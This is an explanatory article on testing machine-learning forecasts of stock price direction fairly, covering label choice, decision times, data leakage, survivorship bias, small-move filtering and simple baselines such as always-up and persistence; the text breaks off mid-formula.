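# Do machine-learning forecasts of stock direction beat simple baselines, and how can that be tested fairly?

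## What a direction forecast is and why the possible edge is small

A direction forecast predicts whether a price will be higher or lower at a stated later time, but not by how much. The price may be that of a single stock or of an index such as the S&P 500, which tracks about 500 large American companies. Researchers have built many machine-learning models for this task, which derive a forecasting rule from past data instead of following one a person wrote. The researchers usually report a hit rate, the percentage of forecasts that turn out right. Zhang (2024), in *Movement Prediction-Adjusted Naive Forecast*, puts the typical published range at 55% to 80%. Economists who study the same prices have mostly found them close to unpredictable from one day to the next. These findings are hard to reconcile, so anyone judging a particular claim needs to know exactly what the model forecast and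 what the researchers compared it with.

### Price, return, direction and hit rate

Write Pₜ for the closing price on day t. Leaving dividends aside, the return is the relative change since the day before:

Rₜ = (Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁) / Pₜ₋₁

The direction dₜ is "up" if Rₜ is positive and "down" otherwise. If fₜ is the forecast for day t, the hit rate over N days is

H = (1/N) × Σ 1[fₜ = dₜ]

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. Here is an invented week for a share that closed at 100.00 on the Friday before, with the calls of an imaginary forecaster.

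| Day | Close | Return | Direction | Forecast | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100.60 | +0.60% | up | up | yes |
| Tuesday | 101.30 | +0.70% | up | down | no |
| Wednesday | 100.50 | −0.79% | down | down | yes |
| Thursday | 101.20 | +0.70% | up | up | yes |
| Friday | 100.70 | −0.49% | down | up | no |

Three correct calls out of five is a hit rate of 60%. Predicting "up" every day would also have scored 60%.

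### Features, training and the test set

A model's inputs are called features. The simplest is the previous day's return. With that feature, each day gives one example, which pairs the previous day's return with the current day's direction. Tuesday's example pairs Monday's return of +0.60% with a rise, and Wednesday's pairs Tuesday's return of +0.70% with a fall.

Training means fitting a rule to the earliest examples. Given only Tuesday and Wednesday, a program might produce the rule "forecast a fall after a gain of more than 0.65%, and otherwise a rise", which fits both days. Tuning means choosing between versions of the model using later examples that were not used in training (the validation set). Suppose the other version is a rule that forecasts a repeat of the last move. On Thursday, after Wednesday's loss, the threshold rule correctly forecasts a rise and the repeat rule wrongly forecasts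 a fall, so the researcher keeps the threshold rule. Friday is the test set, which was not used in training or tuning. Thursday's gain was above 0.65%, so the rule forecasts a fall, and the price falls. The test hit rate is 100%, but it comes from a single forecast that a coin flip would get right half the time, and the 0.65% threshold is arbitrary.

Real studies do the same with more data. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, gave their S&P 500 models nine features, including the last close, an index of expected volatility, the unemployment rate and three indicators computed from past prices. They trained on roughly 3,840 days from 2006 to 2021, set aside the last tenth of those for tuning, and tested on the next 966 days.

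A support vector machine treats each example as a point. With two features, say the returns of the last two days, the points can be plotted on a sheet of paper, each marked "up" or "down", and training finds the line that separates the two groups with the widest margin. Market data do not separate cleanly, so the method allows points on the wrong side of the line but applies a penalty for them. A function called a kernel allows the boundary to be curved. The researcher chooses the penalty and the kernel during tuning. The forecast for a new day depends only on which side of the boundary its point falls.

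A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. For a direction forecast, the last unit usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is used as the probability of a rise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on the training set. Recurrent networks process the days in order and carry a summary forward. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates that control how much of the summary to keep, how much new information to add, and how much to pass on. Because the weights start from random values, two runs of the same network give different forecasts, so Sitaula and Opitz trained each design 30 times and reported the average.

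### Why competition leaves little to predict

Suppose a share closes at 100 and a reliable, widely known method predicts that it will close at 103 tomorrow. Traders who know the method buy at once, which pushes the price towards 103 today. Only new information can then move the price tomorrow. This is the reasoning behind the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect the available information. In 1970, the economist Eugene Fama distinguished three forms of the hypothesis. The weak form covers only past prices, the semi-strong form covers all public information, and the strong form covers private information too. A model trained on past prices bears on the weak form, and one that also uses news bears on the semi-strong form.

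The random-walk hypothesis is an older and stricter idea about how prices behave. In the version that Fama (1995) describes in *Random Walks in Stock Market Prices*, a reprint of a 1965 article, successive price changes are independent. Competition requires less, roughly that the expected change over a short period be zero, a property that mathematicians call a martingale. This leaves room for the size of the moves to be predictable, and it is. Pesaran (2010), in *Predictability of Asset Returns and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, measured daily S&P 500 returns from January 2000 to August 2009 and found a correlation of only −0.068 between one day's return and the next. Between the sizes of the moves, ignoring sign, the correlation was 0.26 at one day's distance and 0.36 at two. Much of the −0.068 was due to the financial crisis. When the same series was cut off at August 2007, the correlation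 was −0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero. Pesaran writes the return as direction times size and concludes that returns are hard to predict because of the direction, which is the factor a direction model has to forecast.

*Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the economics prize that Fama shared that year, reports his 1965 finding that past returns explained less than 1% of the variance of individual stocks' returns. This figure can be roughly converted into a hit rate. If forecasts and returns jointly follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with correlation ρ, the forecast has the right sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Explaining 1% of the variance means ρ = 0.1, which gives a hit rate of about 53%. By the same formula, a hit rate of 55% corresponds to explaining 2.4% of the variance, and 80% to about 65%. Real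 returns have fatter tails than the normal distribution, and a model that uses more than past returns might do better than Fama's figure, so this calculation doesn't refute a published hit rate of 80%, but it does suggest checking the test for faults before trusting the model.

Edges tend not to last, because forecasters move prices when they trade on a pattern. Timmermann and Granger (2002) argue in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* that stable patterns will "self-destruct" once many investors discover them. A machine-learning model trained on ten years of data may therefore have learned a pattern that other traders have since removed.

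Competition should not eliminate the edge entirely, however. If prices already reflected all information, nobody would earn anything by gathering it, and people would stop. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) proposes a model in which prices only partly reflect what informed traders know, which lets those traders recover the cost of gathering information. On that view, we should expect a small edge, held mostly by people who spent money to get it.

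The usual tests may also miss some predictability. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) argues that a model may do poorly on new data only because it had too few observations to learn a real relation, and that standard methods may substantially understate predictability in asset returns. This seems right as a warning against concluding from one failed model that returns are unpredictable. It helps a forecaster less, because a signal too faint to learn is about as useful as no signal. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) takes a similar position, arguing that signals can exist and still be too faint, unstable, crowded or costly to use.

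### Why a small edge does not refute efficiency

Pesaran shows that a market can be efficient even when forecasts of its direction have a hit rate reliably above 50%. Efficiency makes returns above the safe interest rate unpredictable only if investors are also indifferent to risk. Most are not, and they hold shares only if they expect to earn more than the safe rate, so a forecast that shares will on average beat it is both correct and compatible with efficiency. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* uses deliberately rough figures: an extra return of 5% a year and a volatility of 15%. If returns are normally distributed, such an index beats the safe rate in about 63% of years and on 50.8% of days. Any test of efficiency is therefore also a test of some theory about how much reward investors demand for risk, which is known as the joint-hypothesis problem.

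Compensation for risk adds less than one percentage point to a daily hit rate on an average day, so it could hardly account for a steady 60%. Over short horizons, trading costs matter more. In its background paper, the Royal Swedish Academy cites Fama and Blume (1966), who found departures from a random walk so small that trading costs would probably wipe out any profit from them. Later studies with longer series did find statistically significant short-term predictability, but it was strongest in small and rarely traded shares, where it is very difficult to exploit. In its short public text, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2013* (2013), the Academy goes further and denies that anyone can predict prices over the next few days or weeks. The background paper's account of slight predictability, with hardly any profit left after costs, is the better guide to what a direction study might find.

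### Why an accurate price forecast can be useless

Many studies forecast the price itself and report how close the forecasts were. Suppose the forecast for each day of the invented week used earlier is the previous close. The forecasts are 100.00, 100.60, 101.30, 100.50 and 101.20, and they miss by 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50. The average error is only 0.65% of the price, but nobody could trade on these forecasts because they never indicate a rise or a fall.

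*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that the no-change forecast is a copy of the price series shifted by one step. On a chart, its line appears to follow the real one closely, so the copying is hard to see. If the price is a random walk without drift, no other forecast is better in theory. In Sitaula and Opitz's test on the S&P 500, the no-change forecast had an average error of 0.817% and a correlation of 0.9973 with the actual price. None of their five linear models or 24 network designs had a lower average error.

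*High-performance stock index trading* (Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis, 2019) reports both price error and hit rate for an LSTM that forecast the S&P 500 from 2010 to 2018. Its average error was 0.66%, slightly worse than the 0.64% from forecasting no change, and its R² was 99.94%. Its hit rate was 51.05%, and a statistical test showed no sign of skill at predicting direction. The paper also gives an example in which the forecasts with the smaller price error do worse on direction. A price goes from 101 to 100, 98 and 101. Forecasts of 95, 92 and 105 are off by 5 on average but get every direction right, while forecasts of 102, 101 and 97 are off by only 3 on average but get every direction wrong.

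Conversely, a model that cannot beat the no-change forecast on price may still have some skill at direction. Zhang's method moves the last price up or down by a fixed step, depending on a direction forecast. Zhang derives the best step as (2H − 1) times the average daily move, where H is the hit rate. This step reduces the squared error by roughly (2H − 1)² times the square of the average move. For a true hit rate of 55%, which would be a good result in many direction studies, the reduction is 1% of the squared average move. In Sitaula and Opitz's test, where the no-change forecast had a root-mean-square error of 53.16 index points, that would lower the error by at most about 0.27 points, less than the run-to-run variation of even their steadiest network.

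### Chance, baseline and profit

There are therefore three questions to ask about a hit rate: whether it is above chance, whether it is above a baseline (a simple rule that needs little or no learning), and whether trading on the forecasts earns money after costs. A study may answer one of these while seeming to answer another.

Suppose a model correctly predicts the direction of a stock's price on 540 of 1,000 days. This is better than chance, since a fair coin would do that well less than once in a hundred attempts. But if the price rose on 550 of those days, the model did worse than the baseline of always predicting a rise. The model's edge over a coin may also be too small to trade on profitably. If the price typically moves by 0.7% a day, whether the forecast is right or wrong, trading on the model gains an average of 0.056% a day before costs. If opening and closing each day's position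 costs 0.10%, that gain becomes an average loss of 0.044% a day.

A model can also appear profitable when its hit rate shows no edge. Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis report that their LSTM, which had a hit rate of 51.05%, earned 340% on the S&P 500 over the test period, compared with 136% for buying and holding the index. They based trades on the size of the predicted return relative to earlier predictions, not just its sign, and they left out trading costs.

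## Fixing the label and the moment of decision

Two researchers who both forecast "tomorrow's direction" for a share may be forecasting different things. A fair test therefore starts with a written definition of the label, the outcome that decides whether a forecast was right. The definition includes the move's starting and ending prices and the price at which someone acting on the forecast could trade. It also includes the decision time, after which no new information may enter the forecast. In a complete definition, for example, the model might forecast at 09:15 New York time, using only information public by then, whether a share will close above that day's official opening price. An unchanged price would count as a fall, and the trader would buy at the open and sell at the close.

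### Three labels for the same week

Three labels are common in daily forecasting. A close-to-close label compares a day's close with the previous day's close. An open-to-close label compares a day's close with the same day's open. An open-to-open label compares the next day's open with the current day's open. The table adds opening prices to the invented week from the previous section. The share opens at 101.10 on the following Monday.

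| Day | Open | Close | Close-to-close | Open-to-close | Open-to-open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100.80 | 100.60 | up | down | up |
| Tuesday | 101.40 | 101.30 | up | down | down |
| Wednesday | 101.10 | 100.50 | down | down | down |
| Thursday | 100.70 | 101.20 | up | up | up |
| Friday | 101.00 | 100.70 | down | down | up |

The labels agree only on Wednesday and Thursday. Predicting "up" every day scores 60% on the close-to-close and open-to-open labels but 20% on the open-to-close label, so hit rates measured on different labels are not comparable. The labels differ because a close-to-close return has an overnight part and a part earned during trading hours:

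1 + r(close-to-close) = (1 + r(overnight)) × (1 + r(open-to-close))

On Monday the share gained 0.80% overnight and then lost 0.20% during the day, which leaves the 0.60% gain in the close-to-close column.

Each label also implies a different trade. To earn a close-to-close return, a trader must buy at the close and therefore decide shortly before it, when the day's final price, high, low and volume are still unknown. With an open-to-open label, the researcher can use all data up to the close, compute the forecast overnight and assume a purchase at the next open.

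### Moves that are over before the trade

If a label starts too early, the model gets credit for price moves that nobody could have captured. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, measured this for language models that read company news about S&P 500 shares. They fixed three decision times, each with its own trade price: the official open for forecasts made at 09:15, the price at the end of the first half-hour for those made at 10:00, and the next day's open for those made after the close.

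They calculated the rank correlation between the 09:15 forecasts and the shares' moves on the same day, then averaged it over the days from January to July 2026. For three commercial models, the correlation with the close-to-close move was 0.039 to 0.044, which is small but statistically distinguishable from zero. The correlation was 0.074 to 0.077 with the overnight move and between −0.001 and 0.002 with the move after the open. A study using only the close-to-close label would have reported modest skill, but a trader buying at the open would have gained nothing from it. Even the overnight correlation partly reflects price changes that had already happened by 09:15, because trading before the official open starts at 04:00.

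Researchers working with news therefore need a rule that ties each publication time to a trade. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) takes its rule from *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* by Lopez-Lira and Tang. If a headline appears after 16:00 and before 06:00, the trader buys at the next open and sells at that day's close. If it appears between 06:00 and 16:00, the trader buys at the close and sells at the next day's close. This is cautious, since the trader waits nine and a half hours to act on a 06:30 headline. The rule also mixes two labels, so a single hit rate would pool open-to-close and close-to-close outcomes.

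The widely reused StockNet dataset lets a model use tweets posted after the price move it predicts has begun. Xu and Cohen introduced the dataset, along with a neural network of the same name, in *Stock Movement Prediction from Tweets and Historical Prices* (2018). It covers two years of prices and tweets for 88 shares. The label is the direction of the price from the previous trading day's close to the target day's close, but the model receives tweets posted from the previous trading day up to the midnight before the target day. If the target is a Monday, that includes Saturday's and Sunday's tweets, although the label starts from Friday's close. Someone who had read Sunday's tweets could not realistically trade until Monday's open or shortly before it, when the price may already reflect the weekend's news. StockNet's best hit rate was 58.23%, and the published figures do not show how much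 of it came from moves between the close and the open.

### Ties and longer horizons

Prices sometimes end a period unchanged. In the Chinese share data used in *A Tensor-Based Sub-Mode Coordinate Algorithm for Stock Prediction* (2018), 47.1% of the samples rose, 52.3% fell and 0.6% did not change. The previous section's definition of direction, which is common, counts unchanged prices as falls, so always predicting "down" would score 52.9% on these data instead of 52.3%. Even this small difference can matter, because direction studies look for small edges.

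Lengthening the horizon can raise the hit rate without any improvement in the model. An index's average gain grows in proportion to time, while its volatility grows only with the square root of time. For the rough index in the previous section, the chance of beating the safe interest rate rises from 50.8% over one day to 51.9% over five trading days and 53.7% over twenty. A 53.7% hit rate at the twenty-day horizon may therefore reflect only the tendency of shares to rise. A longer horizon also leaves fewer separate outcomes to learn from, since a year contains about 252 daily returns but fewer than 13 non-overlapping twenty-day returns.

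Some researchers remove the general rise in share prices from the label. Dehkordi and colleagues subtract the part of each move that they attribute to the market and to the share's sector. A share that falls by 1% while its sector falls by 2% can then count as a rise. This suits an investor who bets on some shares against others, but the resulting hit rate does not measure how often forecasts got the direction of the price itself right.

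### Dropping small moves

Xu and Cohen also removed every case in which the price change was above −0.5% and at most 0.55%, which was 38.72% of the cases they had selected. They did this before splitting the data by date, so both the training set and the test set lack these small moves. The remaining 26,614 cases included 3,720 test cases, from October to December 2015.

Dropping days with small moves does no harm in the training set, because a researcher may choose past examples in any way that helps the model learn. In the test set, however, it uses the outcome to choose which days to forecast. Nobody knows the evening before whether the next day's move will be larger than half a percent, so nobody could have restricted the forecasts to those days.

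The selection also makes the test easier. Under the normal-distribution assumption from the previous section, if the return turns out to be z standard deviations in size, the forecast has the right sign with probability

Φ(ρz / √(1 − ρ²))

where ρ is again the correlation between forecasts and returns, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ρ = 0.1, the overall hit rate of 53.2% falls to 50.8% on days when the price moves by a fifth of a standard deviation and rises to 58.0% on days with a move of two standard deviations. Dropping the smallest 38.72% of moves raises the overall figure to about 54.6%, with the same model making the same forecasts.

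StockNet's 58.23% can be roughly corrected in the same way, if the filter removed the same share of cases from the test period as from the whole dataset. If the model did no better than a coin flip on the removed cases, its hit rate over all cases would be 55.0%. The normal-distribution formula gives about 55.7%. Either would still be a respectable result, but a good part of the apparent edge over 50% came from the choice of test cases.

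In *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, a study of next-day gold prices, Ma (2026) varied the filter that removes small price moves. Ma measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for forecasts unrelated to the outcome and 1 for perfect ones. Averaged over several neural networks, the coefficient was −0.002 with no filter, 0.082 when Ma kept only moves of at least 0.6%, and 0.092 at 0.8%. If rises and falls are equally common among both forecasts and outcomes, 0.092 corresponds to a hit rate of 54.6% and −0.002 to 49.9%. At 1.0% the coefficient fell to 0.030, which Ma links to the smaller sample. Ma filtered the training data too, so some of the improvement may come from cleaner examples rather than an easier test. Ma also states that the filter depends on the realised return, so no one could apply it when making a forecast. Many studies that use the StockNet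 data omit this warning.

*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022), which uses the same dataset and thresholds, notes that trading costs make small moves hard to profit from, which is a practical argument for the filter. However, a trader who follows the forecasts still opens positions on days with small moves and pays the costs. Xu and Cohen had a different reason for the filter: they wanted to make rises and falls equally frequent. Bergianti, Cioffo and colleagues, in *Avoiding the Pitfalls on Stock Market* (2023), recommend such thresholds because a model trained mostly on rises becomes biased towards predicting them. This is a reason to filter the training data, but not the test data. *Predicting Stock Movement with BERTweet and Transformers* (2025) still uses the thresholds of −0.5% and 0.55%, and the tensor-based study of Chinese shares set its threshold at 2% in either direction.

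Researchers can treat small moves fairly in two ways. They can keep them as a third outcome, as *Using Deep Learning for price prediction by exploiting stationary limit order book* (2018) does for price changes over very short periods, calling them "stationary". Or they can have the model skip the direction forecast when it predicts a small move, provided that this prediction uses only information available at the decision time. The hit rate then covers every direction forecast the model made, including those followed by a small move.

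### Changing one rule at a time

Leakage is any route by which information from after the decision time reaches the model or its evaluation. The usual safeguard is a chronological split, in which the researcher trains on earlier years and tests on later ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, measured what still gets through. ("Alpha" is investors' word for returns earned by skill.)

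They used daily prices and trading volumes from 2010 to 2024 for 439 American shares from the S&P 500 and 186 Chinese shares from the CSI 300 index. The tests covered each year from 2016 to 2024, with training only on earlier data. Six kinds of model ranked the shares every day:

- momentum, a fixed rule that prefers shares with the highest return over the past 20 days;
- ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights;
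- LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees;
- a neural network that also receives data on related shares;
- an LSTM;
- a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

In the clean version, the features end at one day's close, the purchase is made at the next day's open, and the label is the open-to-open return over the following 5 or 20 days. The portfolio holds equal amounts of the shares in the top tenth of the ranking, with trading costs of 0.05%. Zhang and colleagues then changed one rule at a time, kept everything else fixed, and recorded the change in the Sharpe ratio, defined here as the average return divided by its volatility, scaled to a year. For comparison, the rough index used earlier has a Sharpe ratio of 0.33. The table gives their results for American shares at the 5-day horizon. Each column after "Clean" shows the amount added to the clean ratio.

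| Model | Clean | Centred features | Full day's data, trade at that day's open | Full-sample normalisation | Future data in share correlations | Trade at the same close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.49 | 0.00 | 5.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Ridge | 0.68 | 19.43 | 21.65 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| LightGBM | 0.57 | 20.11 | 22.83 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Related-share network | 0.33 | 18.83 | 21.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
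| LSTM | 0.25 | 4.67 | 4.26 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Transformer | −0.20 | 9.19 | 6.09 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

**Centred features.** An ordinary five-day average dated Monday covers the five trading days ending on Monday. Zhang and colleagues shifted such rolling statistics three days forward, so Monday's figure covers the previous Friday to the coming Thursday. The portfolio buys at Tuesday's open, so that window includes its return up to Wednesday's open, and the features contain information about the outcome the model is meant to predict. A chronological split cannot prevent this, because it assigns rows by date, whatever their features contain. The training rows have the same fault, so the model learns to rely on the contaminated features, which are equally useful in the test. The momentum rule gains nothing, because its 20-day return was not shifted.

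**Using the full day's data to trade at that day's open** gives the model information from after the purchase. The features include the day's high, low, close and volume, but the portfolio buys at the opening price. If a share opens at 100 and closes at 104, the features already include that gain when the portfolio "buys" at 100. Even momentum, which has nothing to train, gains 5.41, because a share that rises strongly that day moves up the 20-day ranking. The split again fails to prevent the error, because the features and the purchase have the same date and the mistake is in the order of events within that day.

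Three of the changes are weaker. Full-sample normalisation rescales each feature by its average and spread over all years, including future ones. The same two numbers apply to every share on every day, so they give the model little information about which share will rise tomorrow. Correlations estimated with future returns show which shares move together, but not in which direction. A trader could not in practice buy at the same close that supplies the model's features, but those features contain nothing from after that close.

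These three may not always be safe. The models saw only prices and volumes. Dehkordi and colleagues found the whole relation between news and prices in the overnight move, so pairing evening news with the earlier close could matter a great deal for models that read news. Normalisation may also be riskier in a study of one share that rescales the price by its lowest and highest values over the whole sample. A rescaled price of 0.5 then means that the share will trade much higher at some point, if it has not already.

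The two large effects were otherwise stable, and both were positive in all nine test years in both markets. Ridge regression gained 21.70 and 26.16 on Chinese shares at the same horizon, and 17.43 and 17.69 on American shares at the 20-day horizon. Higher trading costs did not reveal the leakage either. With costs of 0.50%, the clean Sharpe ratio of ridge regression on American shares fell to −2.43, while the two leaky versions still had ratios of 14.67 and 14.73. The smaller gains of the LSTM and the transformer are weaker evidence that such networks resist leakage, because Zhang and colleagues trained each in a single pass over at most 12,000 examples.

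No experienced investor would believe a Sharpe ratio of 20, but a milder version of the same fault, say one contaminated feature among fifty, might produce a believable figure, which is more dangerous for a reader. To look for this fault, Zhang and colleagues altered all data after the decision time and checked whether the forecasts changed. The clean ridge forecasts for 2024 stayed the same, while those from centred features changed. When they replaced the day's high, low, close and volume with values available at the open, the Sharpe ratio of the version trading at that open fell by 35.35 on American shares. *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords* (2013) proposes an even simpler check, which is to replace all the prices and other inputs with random series and run the program again, since any profit that persists points to a bug.

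### Missing companies, revised data and time zones

Random series do not reveal faults in the data, such as survivorship bias, which arises when a dataset contains only companies that still exist, or are still in an index, at the end of the period. Suppose 90 of 100 shares survive and rise on 52% of days, while the other 10 rise on 45% of days before they fail and disappear. A researcher who downloads only the survivors measures a base rate (the share of periods with a rise) of 52% instead of 51.3%. Dehkordi and colleagues avoid this by including a share only on days when it belonged to the S&P 500. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully reconstruct past membership. This should have little effect on the gaps between their clean and leaky runs, which use the same shares, but the clean ratio of 0.68 may be too high.

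Revised data contain information from after the date they are listed under. Bergianti and colleagues give the example of a two-for-one share split, after which data providers halve all earlier prices. A share that traded at 100 now appears in the history at 50, and a model that receives price levels could use this as a sign of the coming split. Percentage returns are the same before and after the adjustment, so they are the safer input. Companies also correct their accounts, sometimes without changing the original filing date.

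Text has a similar problem. Dehkordi and colleagues removed market stories that publishers keep updating without changing the original publication time, and they treat an article that carries only a date as available at the end of that day. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, warn against texts that report the price move the model is supposed to forecast. For economic statistics, a researcher should store when each value became public, as well as the period it describes. Sitaula and Opitz, for example, used the American unemployment rate as a feature, and the government does not publish a month's rate until the following month.

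When markets are in different time zones, matching their returns by date can be misleading even if the dates are correct. New York closes roughly 14 hours after Tokyo on the same calendar date. A table joined by date therefore puts the S&P 500's return for 5 March next to the Tokyo market's return for 5 March, although Tokyo had finished trading before New York opened. Using the American return to "forecast" the Japanese one is leakage, but the reverse is legitimate. Converting every timestamp to one time zone before joining the tables removes the problem.

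## Choosing the baselines a model has to beat

After choosing the label and the decision time, a researcher can calculate how simple rules would score on the same days. The table lists seven such baselines, roughly from easiest to hardest to beat, although the order can change between datasets. In the formulas, p is the base rate and s is the share of the move's variance that comes from the part already known at the decision time.

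| Baseline | Rule | Expected hit rate | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Forecast at random | 50% | Pure luck, if the test is long enough |
| Always-up | Forecast a rise every time | p | Credit for a generally rising market |
| Persistence | Repeat the last direction | p² + (1 − p)² if days are independent | Simple trend-following |
| Reversal | Forecast the opposite of the last direction | 2p(1 − p) if days are independent | Simple bounce-back |
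| Known part | Use the sign of the part of the move that is over | 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π for normal returns | Credit for old price changes |
| Logistic regression | Weigh a few past returns | Depends on the data | Patterns that a linear rule can find |
| Random traders | Hold the share as often as the model does, at random times | Compared on profit | Profit from merely being in the market |

### Coin flips and uninformed forecasts

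A fair coin has an expected hit rate of 50% however often the stock rises, because on average it is right on half of the rising days and half of the falling ones. Its actual hit rate over N days has a standard deviation of 50/√N percentage points, which is 1.8 points over 800 days and 11 points over 20.

Few models forecast rises and falls equally often, so a biased coin makes a better comparison. Suppose a forecaster predicts a rise on a share q of days, and the forecasts have no connection with what the price then does. The expected hit rate is

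H = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = 1/2 + 2(q − 1/2)(p − 1/2)

If prices rise on 55% of days and an uninformed model predicts a rise on 90% of all days, its expected hit rate is 54%, which looks like skill next to a fair coin's 50%. The formula also shows that H increases with q, up to q = 1, when p is above one half. No uninformed forecaster can then expect to do better than predicting a rise every time, so always-up is the next baseline to try.

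### Always predicting a rise

The always-up rule is a special case of the majority-class baseline, which always forecasts the more common direction. Researchers should take the majority from the training data, since nobody knows the test period's majority in advance. This can make the baseline too easy to beat. If prices rose on 54% of training days but only 48% of test days, the baseline forecasts rises and scores 48%, and a model with no skill could beat it by scoring 50%. In that case the comparison should include a coin flip, and preferably the 52% that always predicting a fall would have scored.

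The base rate also has to come from the same label and period as the model's forecasts. *The Day Destroys the Night, Night Extends the Day* (Lou, Polk and Skouras, 2026) reports that SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, had an average quarterly return of 1.84% overnight and 0.21% during trading hours from 1993 to 2023. On those figures, always-up would get most of its advantage overnight and have little on an open-to-close label. But *Give me a break* (Perras and Wagner, 2024) reports nearly equal averages for SPY from 2007 to 2023, of 0.015% per night and 0.014% per trading day. The two papers use different periods and definitions of the opening price, so neither can supply the base rate for another test.

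Another way to remove the advantage of a rising market is to report balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate on rising days and the hit rate on falling days. Always-up gets every rise right and every fall wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50% however often the market rises. *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) uses this measure alongside the majority-class and persistence baselines to distinguish a real signal from the effects of persistence or an unequal number of rises and falls. This combination seems a good minimum for any direction study.

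### Repeating or reversing the last move

The persistence rule is right when two rises or two falls come in a row. If days are independent and each has probability p of a rise, the rule's expected accuracy is p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.53, always predicting a rise is right 53% of the time, and persistence only 50.2%. A paper that uses persistence as its only baseline in a rising market is therefore comparing its model with a rule barely more accurate than a coin flip.

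Persistence does better if successive returns are positively correlated. For normally distributed returns with zero mean and correlation ρ between one day and the next, its expected hit rate is

H = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

This is the first section's formula for forecasts in general, with yesterday's return as the forecast. We can derive it by scaling both returns to a standard deviation of 1 and writing today's as Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)Z, where X is yesterday's return and Z is an independent normal variable. The point (X, Z) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The line where X changes sign and the line where Y changes sign cross at an angle of arccos(ρ). X and Y have different signs when the point falls in one of the two opposite wedges with that angle, which has probability arccos(ρ)/π. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

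The reversal rule forecasts the opposite of the persistence rule, so its hit rate is 1 minus the persistence hit rate, ignoring ties. Pesaran's daily correlation of −0.068 for the S&P 500 would give reversal a hit rate of 52.2%, and his figure of −0.015 for the period before the financial crisis would give it 50.5%. Since one of the two rules will nearly always score above 50%, a researcher should choose between them using the training data.

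Let φ be the correlation between one day's direction and the next, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0. Persistence then scores p² + (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p)φ. At p = 0.53, persistence beats always-up only if φ is above 0.057, and reversal beats it only if φ is below −0.064. For normal returns, these thresholds correspond to return correlations of roughly +0.09 and −0.10. Both of Pesaran's correlations lie between these values, so always-up is usually the hardest of the three to beat on daily index data.

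Persistence is a much stronger baseline when the target is volatility. *Scale or speed?* (2026) tests forecasts of whether volatility will be in its low, middle or high third. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 33.3%, but assuming that the current third will continue gives 55.81% for the United States and 56.82% elsewhere. A standard regression on past volatility raises these figures to 56.22% and 57.51%. The best classifier for the United States scored 1.71 points above the regression, with an uncertainty interval from −1.67 to 5.11, and no classifier matched the regression elsewhere. A researcher who moves from volatility to direction therefore cannot assume that persistence is still a demanding baseline.

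### Why a random walk has no hit rate of its own

Some tables of direction results list a "random walk" with a hit rate of 50%. The usual random-walk forecast is the no-change forecast from the first section. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* explains that, under this model, past data contain no information about the direction of future changes, so the forecast is neither up nor down. Its hit rate therefore depends on how the researcher's program scores a forecast of no change.

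A random walk forecasts no change in price, so its score for direction depends on how the program treats that forecast. Suppose prices rise on 53% of days and fall on the rest. The random walk scores 53% if the program counts no change as a rise, which makes it the same as always-up, and 47% if the program counts no change as a fall, which makes it the same as always-down. It scores 0% if the program requires the forecast and actual changes to have matching plus or minus signs. A score of 50% suggests that the researcher flipped a coin for each day or wrote down the theoretical figure. The random walk's row in the results table needs a note explaining how its score was obtained.

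A random walk with drift adds the average past change to the last price. If that average is positive, the forecast is always a rise. With a short averaging window, the drift can change sign, and the rule starts to follow trends. The choice of drift affects direction forecasts more than price error. Moosa and Burns found in *The random walk as a forecasting benchmark* that, for exchange rates, the version without drift can have the smaller root-mean-square error but does not predict the direction of change any better.

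The same difference affects claims to have beaten the random walk. Moosa and Burns (2014) show in *The unbeatable random walk in exchange rate forecasting* that a conventional economic model of exchange rates can outperform the random walk when judged by direction and profit. If the random walk has no drift, it predicts no direction, so the model still needs to be compared with always-up or the majority class.

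### Using the part of the move that is over

If the label covers a period that starts before the decision time, part of the price move has already happened, and its direction can serve as a forecast without any training. For example, if the label compares today's close with yesterday's and the decision comes just after the open, this baseline forecasts a rise when the share opened above yesterday's close.

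Its hit rate follows from a simple argument. If the overnight move is larger than the move from open to close, the whole day's move must have the same sign as the overnight one. If it is smaller, the later move decides the sign, and it agrees with the overnight move half the time, assuming that rises and falls are equally likely and unrelated to the night before. The expected hit rate is therefore

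H = 1/2 + 1/2 × P(overnight move larger than open-to-close move)

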